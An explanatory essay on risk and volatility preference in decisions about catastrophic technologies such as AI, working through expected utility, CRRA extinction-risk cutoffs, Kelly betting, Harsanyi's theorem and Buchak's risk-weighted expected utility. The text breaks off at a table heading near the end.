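# Volatility preference in decisions about catastrophic and transformative technologies

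## Expected value, variance and attitudes to risk

Volatility preference is a decision-maker's attitude to the spread of possible outcomes when the average outcome stays the same. A volatility-averse person prefers a narrower spread, a volatility-seeking person prefers a wider one, and a neutral person is indifferent. Economists and philosophers mostly discuss this as risk aversion. They developed the theory largely for decisions about money, such as insurance, investments and lottery tickets, and it is harder to apply when one possible outcome is human extinction.

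In a stylised choice, a society can stay on a safe path, on which everyone keeps today's living standard permanently, or adopt a technology with an 80% chance of multiplying living standards by ten and a 20% chance of killing everyone. The economist Charles Jones (2023) poses a choice of this form about artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He thinks the upside and the downside are linked, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the one most likely to be dangerous. If extinction counts as zero consumption, the technology gives eight times today's consumption on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0). Many people would still refuse it. We need to distinguish several easily confused concepts to explain when that refusal is reasonable and what exactly the refuser is averse to.

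### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It needs a unit, such as consumption, life-years or welfare, and changing the unit can change which option has the highest expected value. Variance is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' squared distances from the expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the original unit.

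Suppose a worker will earn either $20,000 or $80,000 next year, with equal chances. The expected value is $50,000 and the standard deviation is $30,000. Suppose also that extra income matters less to her the more she has, and that her utility is the logarithm of her income. Her expected utility is the average of the two logarithms, which equals the utility of a guaranteed $40,000, the gamble's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the $10,000 difference between the expected value and the certainty equivalent, the most she would give up in average income to remove the uncertainty.

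The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* retells his example of a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man has good reason to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper does not.

One traditional argument for relying on expected value is that, over many independent, similar gambles, the average result will almost certainly be close to it. The same entry points out that this is weak support for choices that people make once, or whose results depend on one another. The argument is especially weak when a gamble risks extinction. If the society took its gamble ten times, with each success multiplying living standards by ten, expected consumption would exceed a billion times today's level, but the chance that anyone survived would be about 11%.

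The other main defence is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944. It shows that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Within expected utility theory, a person can therefore be averse to spread in dollars, years of life or the number of survivors, but never to spread in utility itself, because utility is defined as the quantity whose average she maximises.

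### Why variance is a poor guide

Variance treats upward and downward departures from the mean alike, so a rule that penalizes variance also penalizes good surprises. If the technology's good outcome improves from a tenfold rise to a twentyfold one and nothing else changes, the variance quadruples even though nobody is worse off.

It also hides the shape of the spread. Compare two jobs:

- The rare-disaster job pays $110,000 with probability 90% and $10,000 with probability 10%.
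- The rare-windfall job pays $90,000 with probability 90% and $190,000 with probability 10%.

Both jobs have an expected value of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000, but they differ in skewness, the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skewness is about −2.7 for the rare-disaster job and +2.7 for the rare-windfall job. The worker with logarithmic utility values them at roughly $86,500 and $97,000 respectively. Technologies that will probably do good but have a small chance of ending in ruin resemble the rare-disaster job. Variance is even less informative when outcomes have fat tails, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as they become more extreme. The economist Maurice Allais proposed adjusting expected utility itself for standard deviation and skewness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival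 theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) offer a better comparison in *Increasing Risk*, which asks when one gamble is riskier than another in a sense that every risk-averse person would accept. They use the mean-preserving spread, which moves some probability from the middle of a distribution outwards in both directions while keeping the average the same. In the income example, replacing the $80,000 outcome with an even chance of $60,000 or $100,000 makes the worker's prospects riskier but leaves her expected income at $50,000. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) showed that the four-point moves in the original paper can be built from simple three-point moves like this one, and used the three-point moves to repair a mistake in one of the paper's proofs.

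Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that three descriptions of "Y is riskier than X" come to the same thing:

- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever X turns out to be.
- A sequence of mean-preserving spreads leads from X to Y, or as close to Y as one likes.
- No one with a concave utility function, meaning one that never steepens as the good increases, prefers Y to X.

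Riskiness can also be checked by calculation, using the cumulative distributions F of X and G of Y. Y is riskier than X if the area under G − F, added up from the lowest outcome, never falls below zero and totals zero over the full range of outcomes.

Many pairs of gambles fail this test in both directions, including the two jobs. The worker with logarithmic utility prefers the rare-windfall job. Someone who has no use for income above $110,000 prefers the rare-disaster job, which gives him an average of $100,000 in usable income, compared with $92,000 from the other job. Both people are risk-averse. Variance ranks every pair of gambles with the same mean, and the ranking is reliable for people whose utility is quadratic. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that for every other concave, nonlinear utility function, variance and expected utility rank some gambles differently.

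The society's technology is a mean-preserving spread of a guaranteed eightfold rise in consumption, at least if extinction counts as zero consumption, so any risk-averse person would prefer the guarantee. But the society can't choose that guarantee, and its safe path has a far lower average. Whether a volatility-averse person would choose the technology or the safe path therefore depends on how averse they are.

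### The standard utility function

Economists usually put a number on this with the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function. Jones writes it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

where c is consumption, ū is a constant and γ is the risk-aversion coefficient. The value of a little extra consumption is proportional to c^(−γ), so γ sets how quickly additional units lose their worth. "Relative" means that the premium stays the same share of the stakes at any scale: with γ = 1 the worker gives up 20% of her expected income to avoid the gamble, and would do the same if both possible incomes were a thousand times larger.

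| γ | Worth of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Certainty equivalent of the $20,000-or-$80,000 gamble | Utility bounded above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | unchanged | $50,000 | no |
| 1 (logarithmic) | one half | $40,000 | no |
| 2 | one quarter | $32,000 | yes, by ū |
| 3 | one eighth | about $27,400 | yes, by ū |

The last column matters most for transformative technology. When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, although logarithmic utility (γ = 1) grows very slowly. Values of γ just above and just below 1 therefore differ in whether utility is bounded, even though they look similar when the stakes are a year's income.

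The constant ū has no effect on any gamble over money because it adds the same amount to every outcome and cancels out. It matters only when one of the outcomes is death.

### Three attitudes that share a name

People can prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average for quite different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside.

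The one-cup drinker is risk-averse because each additional cup is worth less than the last. The CRRA function represents this attitude, which is what economists usually mean by risk aversion. The other drinker gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Expected utility theory must also represent her attitude with a concave utility function, even though she says each cup is worth the same to her. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the theory therefore neglects a component of instrumental rationality. Her risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory adds this component as a separate weighting of worse outcomes.

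Caution about unknown probabilities is a separate attitude. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 90 balls, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Offered a $100 prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single set of probabilities fits both. People seem to be avoiding the bets whose odds they do not know. One rule that produces this pattern is to judge each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities that the evidence allows. This attitude is relevant to extinction, for which there is no track record, and Jones calls the annual risks in his simplest model "completely made up".

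It matters to keep these apart because an argument about one often doesn't apply to the others. *Risk aversion*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses the "pure" sense only for aversion to spread in whatever the agent ultimately values. It then observes that the returns to altruistic effort diminish much more slowly than the personal value of money, so altruists should be close to neutral in the economist's sense. That is plausible because the ten-thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. But this argument is only about diminishing value, so it gives altruists no reason to stop weighting bad outcomes heavily or to be relaxed about probabilities that nobody knows.

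### Where extinction sits on the scale

Treating extinction as zero consumption produces odd results when γ is 1 or more. CRRA utility then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so extinction would be infinitely bad and no finite benefit could justify the slightest increase in its probability. Jones instead makes death a separate outcome with a utility of zero, and uses ū to set how much higher the utility of life at today's consumption is. When γ is above 1, the model needs a sufficiently large positive ū, because without it every life would have negative utility and death would rank above living.

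Setting the utility of death at zero doesn't affect which option has the higher expected utility, because utility, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has no natural zero. But changing the relative spacing between outcomes can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet scores 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and staying dry without it 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If the same outcomes score 2, 4 and 8, which keeps them in the same order of preference, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4.

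For the society's choice, the spacing determines the risk cutoff, which is the highest probability of extinction at which a given model still favours going ahead:

cutoff = (utility of success − utility today) / (utility of success − utility of extinction)

Jones sets the spacing between the utilities of these outcomes using the sums people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk of dying. A typical American estimate of the value of a year of life is about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. With consumption measured so that today's level is 1, today's life has a utility of 6 and extinction a utility of 0. For a tenfold rise in consumption, the highest acceptable extinction risk is then about 28% for γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), 13% for γ = 2 and 8% for γ = 3. The technology's 20% risk is therefore acceptable only for γ = 1. Making the gain in consumption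 infinite raises the γ = 2 cutoff only to about 14%.

Changing the distance between today's life and extinction on the scale can reverse both verdicts, even if γ, and therefore people's attitude to monetary gambles, stays the same. If today's life is only 3 units above extinction, the cutoff for γ = 2 rises to 23% and the society should go ahead. If it is 12 units above, the cutoff for γ = 1 falls to 16% and the society should refuse. Placing extinction on the scale is therefore a substantive judgement about how bad it is.

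That judgement depends partly on whether extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that his models treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same odds of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two should not be treated as equivalent, and that this could justify lower cutoffs.

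How bad extinction is also depends on who counts. People who hold a person-affecting view judge a choice by its effects on those who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. For them, extinction is terrible because it kills those people, and the absence of later generations makes it no worse. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in what we do now. A longtermist who thinks it is good for future people to exist will consider extinction far worse, because it prevents all of them from existing. The same reasoning applies to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which survivors could never recover. Jones's models include extinction but not these other permanent losses.

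Counting future people does not automatically lower the cutoff. In the stylised choice, they would gain from success in the same proportion as people alive today, so including them scales the gain and the loss equally and does not change their ratio. The ratio changes when later generations would have become rich anyway through ordinary growth, because they would gain little from the technology but would still lose everything if it failed. In Jones's model of this case, with bounded utility, the cutoff falls towards zero as the discount on the future disappears, provided the technology does not also make people live longer.

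## When expected utility theory favours the less variable option

Someone who maximises expected utility rejects an option with higher average consumption when the extra consumption adds too little utility to offset the added chance of a bad outcome. The threshold depends on γ and on how much worse extinction is than ordinary life. The society's choice between today's living standard and the risky technology is simple enough to solve exactly.

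### The tenfold-consumption example

On the scale taken from Jones, success raises consumption from 1 to 10, extinction has a utility of 0 and life today has a utility of 6. Each γ needs its own constant to give today's life that utility:

- γ = 1: u(c) = 6 + log c
- γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c
- γ = 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

When γ = 2, success has a utility of 7 − 1/10 = 6.9. If the probability of extinction is p, the technology's expected utility is 6.9 × (1 − p), and the safe path offers 6 for certain. The two are equal at the risk cutoff, p = 0.9/6.9, or about 13%. At a 20% risk the technology's expected utility is only 5.52, so the society refuses, even though expected consumption is eight times today's. It values the gamble the same as living permanently on 68% of today's consumption. A society with γ = 1 accepts the same gamble because its expected utility is 6.64, equivalent to a guaranteed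 90% rise in consumption.

The same arithmetic gives the cutoff for other prizes:

| γ | Consumption doubles | Rises tenfold | Rises a hundredfold | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 27.7% | 43.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

With γ = 1, a 20% risk of extinction becomes acceptable once success multiplies consumption by about 4.5. With γ = 2, no increase in consumption would make that risk acceptable. For any γ above 1, the highest acceptable risk cannot exceed 1/(1 + 6(γ − 1)), however much the technology raises consumption. A society that counted extinction as zero consumption and maximised expected consumption would accept any risk below 90% for a tenfold rise.

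### Repeated gambles with no way back

Suppose the society with γ = 1 takes the 20% gamble, survives, and is then offered another tenfold rise at the same risk. Its utility is now 8.30 and the second gamble has an expected utility of 8.48, so it accepts again. It refuses a third gamble, because the expected utility of 10.33 is below the 10.61 it already has. Each tenfold rise adds the same 2.3 units, but a richer society has more to lose, so its cutoff falls from 28% to 22% and then to 18%. With γ = 2, the cutoff falls much more steeply, from 13% for the first tenfold rise to 1.3% for the second.

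Diminishing utility therefore gives the society a reason to stop, and it needs one, because a single failure ends the sequence.

An agent who is risk-neutral about total welfare has no such stopping point. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this with Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruism, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). After Bankman-Fried agreed "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, Cowen asked whether he would keep playing a double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing.

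Each round multiplies expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 times the starting value. All of this value comes from the roughly 1 in 840 chance that anything survives, in which case there are 1,024 Earths. After thirty rounds, the expected value is about 1.8 times the starting value, and the chance of survival is below two in a billion.

Bankman-Fried did not refuse to play, though his main caveat was that the second Earth must be a real addition, not a place humanity would have settled anyway. When Cowen suggested that the game would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence". Risk neutrality does recommend playing every round when the number of rounds is fixed. But if the number has no limit, no stopping point is best, because playing one more round always beats stopping, and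 never stopping destroys everything with probability one. In March 2024, after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, Judge Lewis Kaplan called him a man who would "flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen 2024) sets this remark beside the interview.

### Kelly's rule and ergodicity economics

One response is that a person facing repeated gambles shouldn't maximise an average. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets tips over a private wire and can bet on them at even odds. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. Betting everything on every tip maximises his expected capital, but the first wrong tip ruins him, so if he plays indefinitely he goes broke with probability one.

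Suppose that he instead stakes a fixed fraction ℓ of his capital each time. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + ℓ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − ℓ. Over a long run the proportions of wins and losses settle close to q and p, so his growth rate per bet approaches

G = q log(1 + ℓ) + p log(1 − ℓ)

which is highest when ℓ = q − p. At Cowen's odds of 51 to 49, Kelly's gambler stakes 2% of his money each time, and a rival who always stakes some other fraction will eventually fall behind him and stay behind. He acts as if he had logarithmic utility, but Kelly's reason had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. The logarithms of successive returns add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week and never reinvest his winnings, Kelly wrote, he should go back to maximising expected winnings.

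The physicist Ole Peters and several collaborators have used the same mathematics to build a wider criticism of expected utility theory, called ergodicity economics. A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel players equals the average that one player experiences over time. Wealth that grows by multiplication is not ergodic. For example, suppose a coin toss raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 0.9, so a player who leaves everything in the game will lose about 5% a round in the long run. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) calls the positive expected value of such a gamble misleading because it describes an infinite group of gamblers to which the individual has no access.

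In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Peters treats the logarithm as the growth rate of a multiplicative process, not as a utility function, and complains that people can abuse the arbitrariness of utility to justify recklessness. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which he wrote with Murray Gell-Mann, proposes maximising the time-average growth of anything that grows by a random process, not just money.

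Some experimental evidence supports this as a description of behaviour. David Meder and colleagues, in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, let wealth grow by multiplication in one condition and by addition in another. Subjects chose as if their utility were roughly logarithmic in the first condition and roughly linear in the second, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not settle whether people should choose this way, and Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, cites published criticism of it.

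Toda's own comparison concerns an investor who divides her money between a risky and a safe asset. If the risky asset returns μ on average with volatility σ, and the safe one returns r, a growth maximiser puts a share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. Under expected utility theory the share is (μ − r)/(γσ²), so the two are equal only when γ = 1. With an extra return of 4% a year and volatility of 20%, the growth maximiser puts all her money into the risky asset, while an investor with γ = 2 puts in half. Toda adds that ergodicity economics does not yet explain how someone should divide income between spending and saving over a lifetime, a standard exercise for graduate students. His title overstates what he shows, but the portfolio result is sound. It means that the growth rule imposes one attitude to risk on everybody.

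### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson made that complaint decades earlier, in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a 1971 paper reprinted in a collection on the Kelly criterion (Samuelson, 2011). He accepted that Kelly's gambler is virtually certain to end up richer than anyone following an essentially different rule, but denied that this makes the rule best for someone whose utility isn't logarithmic. The cases where Kelly's gambler ends up poorer become rarer as the sequence gets longer, but they can also become more extreme, and an expected utility maximiser has to count them. Kelly had partly conceded this, writing that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich.

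William Ziemba, who has spent much of his career defending Kelly investing, grants that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) reports a simulation in which a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake. In 1,000 runs with Kelly stakes, the median final wealth was $17,269, 166 runs ended above $100,000, and the worst ended at $18. Halving the stakes lowered the median to $8,043 and left only one run above $100,000, but raised the worst result to $145. The mathematics of growth does not determine which of these distributions the gambler should prefer.

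In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) consider someone who chooses a policy once and lives with it over a long horizon, during which the effects of good and bad shocks multiply together. As the horizon lengthens, the mix of good and bad shocks that dominates her expected utility generally differs from the mix she should expect to see. If her relative risk aversion, γ, is below 1, her choice responds to an improbably lucky history, and if γ is above 1, to an improbably unlucky one. The typical history dominates only at γ = 1, as in Kelly.

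For a player who stays fully invested in the coin toss above, their formula gives a dominant history of about 71% heads when γ = 0 and about 29% heads when γ = 2. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of 71 or more heads is about 1 in 60,000. So Kelly and Samuelson disagree about whether such histories should guide a decision, and neither made a mathematical error. Eden and colleagues take no side, but they point out that their model also fits a population that grows or shrinks at random, with extinction in place of ruin.

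However, Kelly's rule gives little help with the society's choice. Kelly said it applies when the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary his stake, but the society cannot stake 2% of itself and hold back the rest. If it could lose everything in a single round, its long-run growth rate would be minus infinity, whether the risk of extinction was 49% or one in a billion. Every real option, including the safe path, carries some small recurring risk, so over an endless horizon they would all score minus infinity and the rule could not rank them. Expected utility theory can rank them if extinction has a finite value.

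### Risk neutrality about total welfare

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published in 1955, gives Bankman-Fried's position a better argument than one would expect from the coin flip. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that an impartial planner's preferences do too, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that the planner must maximise the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the planner also treats people equally, the weights are equal, and the planner is neutral to spread in total utility.

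A planner who is averse to variation in total utility will sometimes reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose two people can each have a utility of 4 for certain, or take a single fair coin toss that gives them both 10 or both 0. Each prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of 5. A planner who maximises the expected square root of the total prefers the guarantee, by 2.83 to 2.24, though this caution doesn't seem to serve either person.

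The theorem still leaves the planner averse to risk in consumption, because each person's utility function already includes that person's aversion to risk. If everyone has γ = 2, a Harsanyi planner adds up identical utilities, gets the same 13% cutoff, and turns down the technology at a 20% risk. Amartya Sen and others have also objected that the utilities in the theorem represent only choices among lotteries and may not measure how well people's lives go. A planner who is risk-neutral about the sum of these utilities may therefore not be risk-neutral about total happiness.

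Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people, so it also doesn't cover Cowen's game. People alive today would face a 49% chance of death and gain nothing from a distant second Earth, so they would all refuse to play if they were self-interested. The case for playing rests on the people who would live on the second Earth. A utilitarian can extend the theorem to them only by adding a premise about the value of creating lives, which someone with a person-affecting view rejects. With that premise, the limit on each person's utility no longer rules out playing, because there is no limit on the number of people.

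### The price of unbounded and bounded utility

The St Petersburg game is a problem for anyone who accepts unbounded utility. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes a version in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives 2^N if that happens on the Nth toss. The probability of this is 1/2^N, so each length of game adds 1 to the expected payout, and the total is infinite. Someone who maximised expected money would pay any fixed sum for a ticket, even though half of all tickets pay only 2.

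In this version, if utility is the logarithm of the payout, the ticket is worth the same as 4 for certain. Its expected utility is finite only because the prizes grow slowly enough. If the Nth prize is instead e raised to the power 2^N, its logarithm is 2^N and the expected utility is infinite again. For any unbounded utility function, some sequence of prizes makes the expected utility infinite.

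The society with γ = 1 has the same problem even without an infinite series. It would accept a 99% risk of extinction if success raised consumption by a factor of about 10^258, and it would accept any risk below 100% if success made consumption infinite. Jones finds this last result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature focuses on values of γ above 1. When asked where his utilitarianism might break down, Bankman-Fried said he no longer knew the right framework when utility was infinite.

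A ceiling on utility removes these results, but it also means that enormous gains hardly count. Once the society with γ = 2 has reached a consumption of 10, its utility is 6.9 out of a possible 7, and it would refuse a 2% risk of extinction in return for unlimited wealth. With γ = 3, it would refuse a risk of one in a thousand. A ceiling may be sensible for consumption, since one person can only do so much with it, but it is harder to accept for the number of good lives. In a large enough civilisation, a planner with such a ceiling would treat rescuing another billion people as worth almost nothing, though each of them would have as much to lose as anyone else.

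Utility functions with and without a ceiling both have implications that most people would rather not accept. The case for a ceiling seems fairly strong when a technology could make existing people richer, and utility has a ceiling when γ is 2 or 3. When a decision affects how many people will ever live, both kinds of function have uncomfortable implications.

### What small bets reveal about large ones

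All these results depend on γ, and estimating it from people's choices between gambles, the obvious method, can go badly wrong. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson described a colleague who turned down an even bet to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. Samuelson called this a fallacy about large numbers. Someone who takes a hundred bets can still lose $10,000, though the chance is one in 2^100, and a person living at bare subsistence might refuse any number of them. Samuelson also proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must refuse the whole series. He would refuse the last bet, which makes the one before it the last, and so on back to the first.

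Ross (1999) replied that people who follow expected utility theory will quite often accept a long series of good bets. The two results are compatible, because a person who refuses a bet at their present wealth may well accept it when they are richer. The hundred bets have an average profit of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem (2000) shows how strong the condition "at every level of wealth" is. Suppose someone with a concave utility function refuses, at every level of wealth, an even bet to gain $110 or lose $100. The extra $110 must have less utility for her than the $100 she might lose. Since each dollar is worth no more than the one before it, a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. The same holds for the next $210 and for every later one. A dollar that comes after a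 gain of $21,000 is therefore worth less than a hundredth of a cent today, and even an infinite gain is worth no more than $2,310 at today's value. Using tighter bounds, Rabin showed that she must refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum.

Hardly anyone is that cautious, yet many people refuse the small bet. Rabin concluded that diminishing utility of wealth cannot explain why they refuse, and suggested that people feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size. For someone with $100,000 and a CRRA utility function, refusing the small bet requires a γ of about 90. If the society adopted that figure, its cutoff would be below 0.2% even for infinite consumption. A γ estimated from small laboratory bets is therefore a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept. Evidence from large stakes, such as careers and retirement savings, is less vulnerable to Rabin's argument, but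 those stakes are still far smaller than extinction.

### Limited liability and a preference for variance

An agent can also prefer more variance because someone else bears part of the loss. The owners of a company with limited liability keep whatever remains after it has paid its debts. If the debts exceed the assets, the owners receive nothing but owe nothing further. Their payoff is therefore a convex function of the assets, flat at zero below the level of the debts and rising one for one above it. A mean-preserving spread in the value of the assets can raise the owners' average payoff but never lower it.

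Suppose a company owes $80 million and can choose between two projects:

| | Final assets | Owners receive on average | Creditors receive on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $100m for certain | $20m | $80m |
| Risky project | $160m or $30m, equal chances | $40m | $55m |

The risky project has a lower expected value than the safe one, $95 million against $100 million, and a much wider spread of outcomes. The owners still gain $20 million on average by choosing it, because the creditors lose $25 million. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this conflict in 1976, and lenders write restrictions into loan agreements partly to prevent it. An owner with her whole fortune in the company might still choose the safe project, since the risky one leaves her with nothing half the time. A shareholder with small stakes in many companies has much less reason to do so.

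Accidents that harm outsiders produce the same incentive. If a laboratory with assets of $50 million could cause a pandemic costing $50 billion, courts could recover at most a thousandth of the damage from it, and the people who might fall ill, unlike lenders, have no contract in which to demand precautions. Extinction differs in that the owners would die too. Suppose that success would multiply their own consumption by 1,000 and everyone else's by ten. With γ = 1, the owners would accept an extinction risk of up to 54%, nearly twice the cutoff for everyone else. With γ = 2, their cutoff is 14.3%, barely above the 13% for everyone else, because a thousandfold gain is worth little more to them than a tenfold one.

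## Decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes

Under expected utility theory, the society with γ = 2 has a reason to turn down a 20% risk of extinction because a tenfold rise in consumption adds little to its utility. Some philosophers think it can also have a second reason, because people may reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes. Maurice Allais described the best-known evidence for this in 1953.

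### The Allais choices

Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the four gambles as follows:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| B | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| C | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1m | $1m |

People tend to take the guaranteed $1m when offered A or B, but they tend to take C (a 10% chance of $5m) over D (an 11% chance of $1m).

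No utility function for money, however curved, fits both choices. Preferring B to A requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring C to D requires it to be smaller.

One defence of expected utility theory, which Mogensen traces to Howard Raiffa, is to describe the outcomes more fully. Leaving with nothing after passing up a guaranteed million may feel worse than leaving with nothing when that was likely anyway, and if these are different outcomes, the contradiction goes away. Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Lara Buchak's alternative allows. But if its users can redescribe outcomes freely, the theory rules out very few preferences.

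### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak leaves the outcomes alone and adds a third ingredient to utility and probability. Her risk function r gives the weight r(p) that a person places on the best share p of outcomes. It never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. To find an option's risk-weighted expected utility (REU):

1. Rank the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ.
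2. Start with u₁, which the option guarantees.
3. For each step up the ranking, multiply the gain in utility by r of the probability of getting at least that far.
4. Add the results.

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that happen in only a few cases get less weight than their probability, and the person is risk-avoidant.

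Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of a job at a start-up with a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). The job's expected utility is 4.01. To calculate its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with the risk function r(p) = p², the guaranteed 1 counts in full, the 80% chance of at least 3 more adds 0.64 × 3 = 1.92, the 30% chance of at least another 2 adds 0.09 × 2 = 0.18, and the 1% chance of the last unit adds almost nothing. The REU is 3.10, so someone with this risk function would prefer a dull job with a guaranteed utility of 3.5.

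The same function reproduces the Allais choices. If $0, $1m and $5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then B beats A by 1 to 0.990, and C beats D by 0.020 to 0.012.

In the tenfold-consumption example with γ = 2, success has a utility of 6.9, life today 6 and extinction 0. At a 10% risk of extinction, the technology's expected utility is 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.21, which is above 6, so an expected utility maximiser accepts. With r(p) = p², the technology's REU is 0.81 × 6.9 = 5.59, which is below 6, so the society refuses. It still believes the risk is 10%, but it gives extinction 19% of the weight.

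| γ | Cutoff under expected utility | Cutoff with r(p) = p² | Cutoff with r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 15.0% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

Squaring roughly halves the cutoff because, for a small risk p, (1 − p)² is close to 1 − 2p. But it doesn't solve the problems of unbounded utility. With γ = 1, the society would still accept a 99% risk of extinction for a large enough rise in consumption, though the rise would have to be by a factor of about 10^26,000 instead of 10^258.

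Buchak argues that people are free to pick a risk function because a person pursuing her ends has two goals, making sure that things don't go too badly and keeping a chance that they go very well, and there is no argument for how she must trade one against the other. *Buchak on risk and rationality* describes the theory's formal foundation, her representation theorem, which recovers a unique probability function and a unique risk function from any preferences that satisfy its axioms.

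As the same 2014 article points out, her theory permits every preference that expected utility theory permits, since a person may still choose r(p) = p.

### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

If reasonable people have different risk functions, someone who decides for all of them has to pick one. Buchak's Risk Principle is to use a person's own attitude if you know it, and otherwise to assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that a reasonable person could hold.

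Her argument depends on who could complain about a gamble. If no reasonable person would reject it as too risky, the people it harms can't fault the chooser for taking it. But if some reasonable people would reject it, the person who bears the loss may be one of them. For example, a driver who finds that her back seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late.

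But people could also complain that the chooser was too timid. Buchak admits that she does not know why only one of these complaints should count, and relies on our ordinary treatment of caution as the default. This is the weakest step in the argument, especially for a technology that might save lives, because people could die waiting for it.

She suggests, speculatively, that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of outcomes at most about five times as much as the better half. The function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to that limit, with 82% of the weight on the worse half. She then applies it to a simple choice between two climate policies, with utilities that she picked for illustration:

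| Effect on future people | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
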